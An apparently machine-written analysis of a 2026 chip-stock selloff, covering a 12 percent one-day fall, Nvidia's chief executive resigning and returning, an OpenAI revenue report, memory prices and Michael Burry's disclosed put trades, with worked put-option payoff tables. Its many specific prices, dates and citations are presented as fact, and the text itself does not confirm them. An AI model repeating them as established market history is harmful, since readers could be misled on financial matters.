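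The largest one-day fall of the year, 12.25 percent, came on 5 November. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026) attributed it to fears that Democratic victories in the midterm elections would bring tighter limits on building data centres. President Trump blamed the Democrats, while Jay Hatfield, chief executive of Infrastructure Capital Advisors, called it "a true panic" and thought it was entirely about chip stocks and a possible slowdown in AI.

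This explanation is plausible, because limits on building data centres would reduce demand for chips. The selling also started in chip and AI stocks before it spread to every sector of the S&P 500. But Americans had voted on Tuesday, two days earlier, and new limits were still only possible. Hatfield and Trump were giving their opinions on why other people had sold. The election probably contributed, but a 12 percent fall in one day looks too large to result from a change in the odds of future regulation, unless investors were already nervous.

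### Nvidia's chief executive leaves and returns

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. *NVIDIA Rises 2% Despite Michael Burry Adding to Chip Shorts* (Moadel, 2026) reports that his departure lowered Nvidia's shares and raised those of AMD and Broadcom, which investors expected to benefit.

The chip index fell 10.73 percent on 20 November, when Nvidia's stock fell for the seventh day in a row. The next trading day, Monday 23 November, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang and the index rose 14.03 percent. On Tuesday it fell 7.88 percent. In *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw*, Ehsan (2026) found only two other reversals this sharp since 1994, in March 2020 and April 2025.

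The rebound suggests that worry about Nvidia's leadership had contributed to the earlier losses. But Nvidia can make up at most 12 percent of the index at a rebalancing, so even a 30 percent jump in its shares would have added less than 4 percentage points. Most of Monday's gain must have come from other companies. If AMD and Broadcom stood to gain from Huang's departure, his return should have been bad news for them. Investors seem to have traded chip stocks as a group, with little attention to which company the news helped.

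Tuesday's fall is harder to explain. Analog Devices shares fell 17 percent after the company reported record results but forecast a lower gross margin. A report that the US might raise tariffs on several Asian countries came out around the same time, but Ehsan found nothing connecting it to the fall.

### The OpenAI report of December

The index closed above 10,000 on 3 December and fell 6.4 percent the next day. According to Ehsan, The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20 percent below the company's internal target. Nvidia also said it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts.

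The pattern of losses fits the OpenAI report better than it fits Nvidia's late accounts. AMD and Broadcom, which both had deals to supply OpenAI, fell about 8 percent, more than the index. The chip fund SMH, which had 17 percent of its money in Nvidia, fell slightly less than SOXX, which had 6 percent. SMH should have fallen more if Nvidia's accounts had been the main worry.

The chip index had also dropped 3.6 percent in April after a similar report about OpenAI. This is the best-supported explanation for any of the large falls. AI companies need growing revenue to pay for computing power, so one whose sales have stalled may eventually order less. But two flat months at one company are weak evidence about the whole industry.

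### Did profits fall too?

Profits had not fallen by early December. Micron and Sandisk reported record earnings in the autumn and forecast further growth, and Nvidia's revenue was still growing.

Memory prices were still rising in the third quarter, but far more slowly. In July, TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM contract prices would rise 13 to 18 percent and NAND prices 10 to 15 percent, less than a third of the rises it had forecast for the second quarter. If its forecasts for both quarters were right, conventional DRAM cost 3.4 to 3.8 times as much in the third quarter as in late 2025.

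TrendForce gave several reasons for the slowdown. Phone and PC makers had reached the limit of what they could afford, long-term agreements covered part of the server market, and prices were already very high. Some kinds of phone storage had become easier to get. Data centres were still short of DRAM, but because of the CPU shortage they were storing some of the solid-state drives they bought.

The memory companies forecast higher revenue for the fourth quarter. The main contrary evidence was GF Securities' warning of a NAND glut in November.

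Profits remained vulnerable to lower prices because price increases accounted for most of the growth in revenue. Global chip revenue in the first quarter was 79 percent higher than a year earlier and average selling prices were 57 percent higher, according to industry figures in *SOXX Is Splitting 3-for-1 Again* (Thoelcke, 2026), so volume had grown by only about 14 percent (1.79 ÷ 1.57).

If earnings forecasts had stayed the same from the end of June until 4 December, the chip index's forward P/E would have fallen from about 26 to about 18. If forecasts had risen, the ratio would have fallen further. Unless analysts cut their forecasts a lot, the index fell because investors paid less for each dollar of expected profit.

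This reversed much of what happened in April and May, and it fits Burry's view that momentum buying had pushed prices too high. But spring buyers also turned out to have better reasons to buy than the forecasts of the time suggested. Between April and the end of June, analysts raised their forecast of chip companies' earnings growth in 2027 from 35 percent to 49 percent. For every $100 of earnings in 2026, the forecast for 2027 rose from $135 to $149, or about 10 percent, on top of any increase in the 2026 forecast.

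Investors may also have been right to pay less for chip stocks by December, since share prices fell before profits did in 2000 too. If profits collapse in 2027 or 2028, a price of 18 times the profits forecast in June will have been expensive.

### Burry's trades

Burry disclosed many of his trades on Substack:

| Date | Trade |
| --- | --- |
| 24 April | Had bought SOXX puts expiring in January 2027, with a strike of $330 |
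| 1 July | Had sold Micron shares short at $1,051.87 |
| Late September | Had replaced short positions with puts, including Micron puts with a strike near half the share price |
| Mid-October | Had moved most of his bearish bets into Nasdaq-100 puts expiring in April 2027 and SMH puts expiring in June 2027 |
| Early November | Had sold a quarter of the SMH puts |
| 12 November | Had doubled the Nasdaq-100 puts and bought back some SMH puts |
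| 20 November | Had sold half of his Nvidia and SMH puts |
| By 25 November | Had sold the remaining SMH puts and closed the Nasdaq-100 puts |

Ehsan's *Michael Burry Swapped Shorts for Micron Puts* (2026) reported the September trade, and Duprey's *Michael Burry Says Stocks Could Peak Within 9 Months* (2026) reported the October trades. EconoTimes' *Michael Burry Says He Cut Caterpillar Bearish Exposure by 75%* (2026) reported the sale in early November.

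The Chinese news site 钛媒体 reported in *大空头”投资者迈克尔·伯里减持英伟达看跌期权，锁定部分收益* that Burry's sales of 20 November locked in a considerable gain. SMH closed at about $400 that day. It was 10 percent higher on 4 December, even after falling that day, so Burry had sold at a good time. 金融界's *大空头”Burry最新持仓* (2026) relied for the last sales on an account that tracks his trades, and The Korea Daily's *Michael Burry* (2026) reported that he closed the Nasdaq-100 puts two weeks after doubling them. If both are right, he no longer held either of his two main bets when chip stocks fell on 4 December.

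Burry probably did less well on the SOXX puts he disclosed in April. SOXX split three-for-one on 5 November, so a fair comparison has to adjust for that. Each put with a strike of $330 became three puts with a strike of $110.

| Date | SOXX price | Price in pre-split terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next close after 24 April | about $452 | about $452 |
| 4 June | $605.39 | $605.39 |
| 10 August | $543.27 | $543.27 |
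| 22 October | about $492 | about $492 |
| 20 November | about $123 | about $370 |
| 4 December | $137.60 | $412.80 |

The June price comes from FinancialContent's *iShares Trust S&P Semiconductor Index Fund*. By 4 December SOXX was about 9 percent lower than when Burry disclosed the bet, so he had been right about the direction. But the fund had never closed below the puts' strike price, and it would have had to fall another 20 percent to reach it in the few weeks before they expired.

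Burry may have sold these puts by then. According to Duprey, Burry said in October that he was closing his bearish positions except the Nasdaq-100, SMH, Palantir and Oracle puts. Selling then would probably have meant a loss, because SOXX was still above its April price and the puts had less time left. Duprey's account may be incomplete, because Burry reported holding bets against Caterpillar and Nvidia in November.

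His overall result is also unclear. Duprey notes that the October disclosure left out position sizes and the prices paid. Burry (2026) had called shorting "a highly risky activity" in *MEGA Trading Post/Short Thoughts Mash-Up June 2, 2026*. He wrote that a careful short seller cuts losses quickly, but that those losses can add up to "death by a thousand cuts" while the market keeps rising.

### How a correct bet can lose money

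The buyer of a put pays for it in advance. At expiry, the put is worth the strike minus the share price, or nothing if the share price is higher. A buyer who holds the put to expiry therefore profits only if the share price is then below the strike by more than the put cost.

A trade reported on 20 November shows how large that fall can be. An investor paid $93 million for 20,000 SMH puts with a strike of $380, expiring in September 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Investor Spends $93 Million on Puts Betting Semiconductor ETF Will Fall* (2026). Each put normally covers 100 shares, so the investor paid $46.50 a share. SMH was trading at about $413 at the time.

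| SMH at expiry | Fall from $413 | Value of the puts | Profit or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $400 | 3% | $0 | −$93 million |
| $360 | 13% | $40 million | −$53 million |
| $333.50 | 19% | $93 million | $0 |
| $280 | 32% | $200 million | +$107 million |

Even if SMH falls 13 percent, the investor will lose more than half the money. EconoTimes reports that the trade is profitable below $380, but someone who holds the puts until they expire needs a price below $333.50 to profit.

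The investor can also sell the put before it expires, as Burry did in November. The put can be valuable even while the share price is above the strike, because the price might fall. It is worth more when the share price drops, when traders expect larger moves and when more time is left. A put bought before a long rise can lose most of its value before the fall begins. In early June, SOXX was 34 percent above its late-April price, and the $330 strike was 45 percent below the market price.

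### What Burry predicted

Burry's 8 May post gave no date for the peak and no size for the fall, so it is too vague to call simply right or wrong. If "the last months of the 1999-2000 bubble" means that a peak was only months away, the phrase fits the chip index well, since the index reached its record 45 days later. Someone who sold chip stocks on 8 May missed a further 24 percent gain but was better off by December than someone who kept them.

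Burry's statement fits the wider market less well. He was writing about stocks in general, and on 4 December the S&P 500 was within 2 percent of its 8 May level. Even the chip index had lost far less than it did after March 2000.

In October Burry gave a more specific timeframe, saying the market could reach a major peak within nine months, or by about mid-July 2027. Duprey pointed out that if the peak came in the ninth month, Burry's April and June puts would already have expired.

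The chip index had already peaked almost four months before he gave that estimate. 格隆汇's *大空头”Burry加码做空纳指及半导体股，警告AI热潮或陷入“牛市陷阱* (2026) reports that by mid-November Burry was comparing the Nasdaq-100's high of 6 October to the top in 2000 and expected chip and technology stocks to fall markedly by the middle of 2027. Unless the Nasdaq-100 sets a new record in 2027, the peak came about a week before he predicted it.

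Moadel reports that in his post of 12 November, Burry also predicted that earnings would decline over the next couple of years. The companies' results up to December still showed earnings rising.
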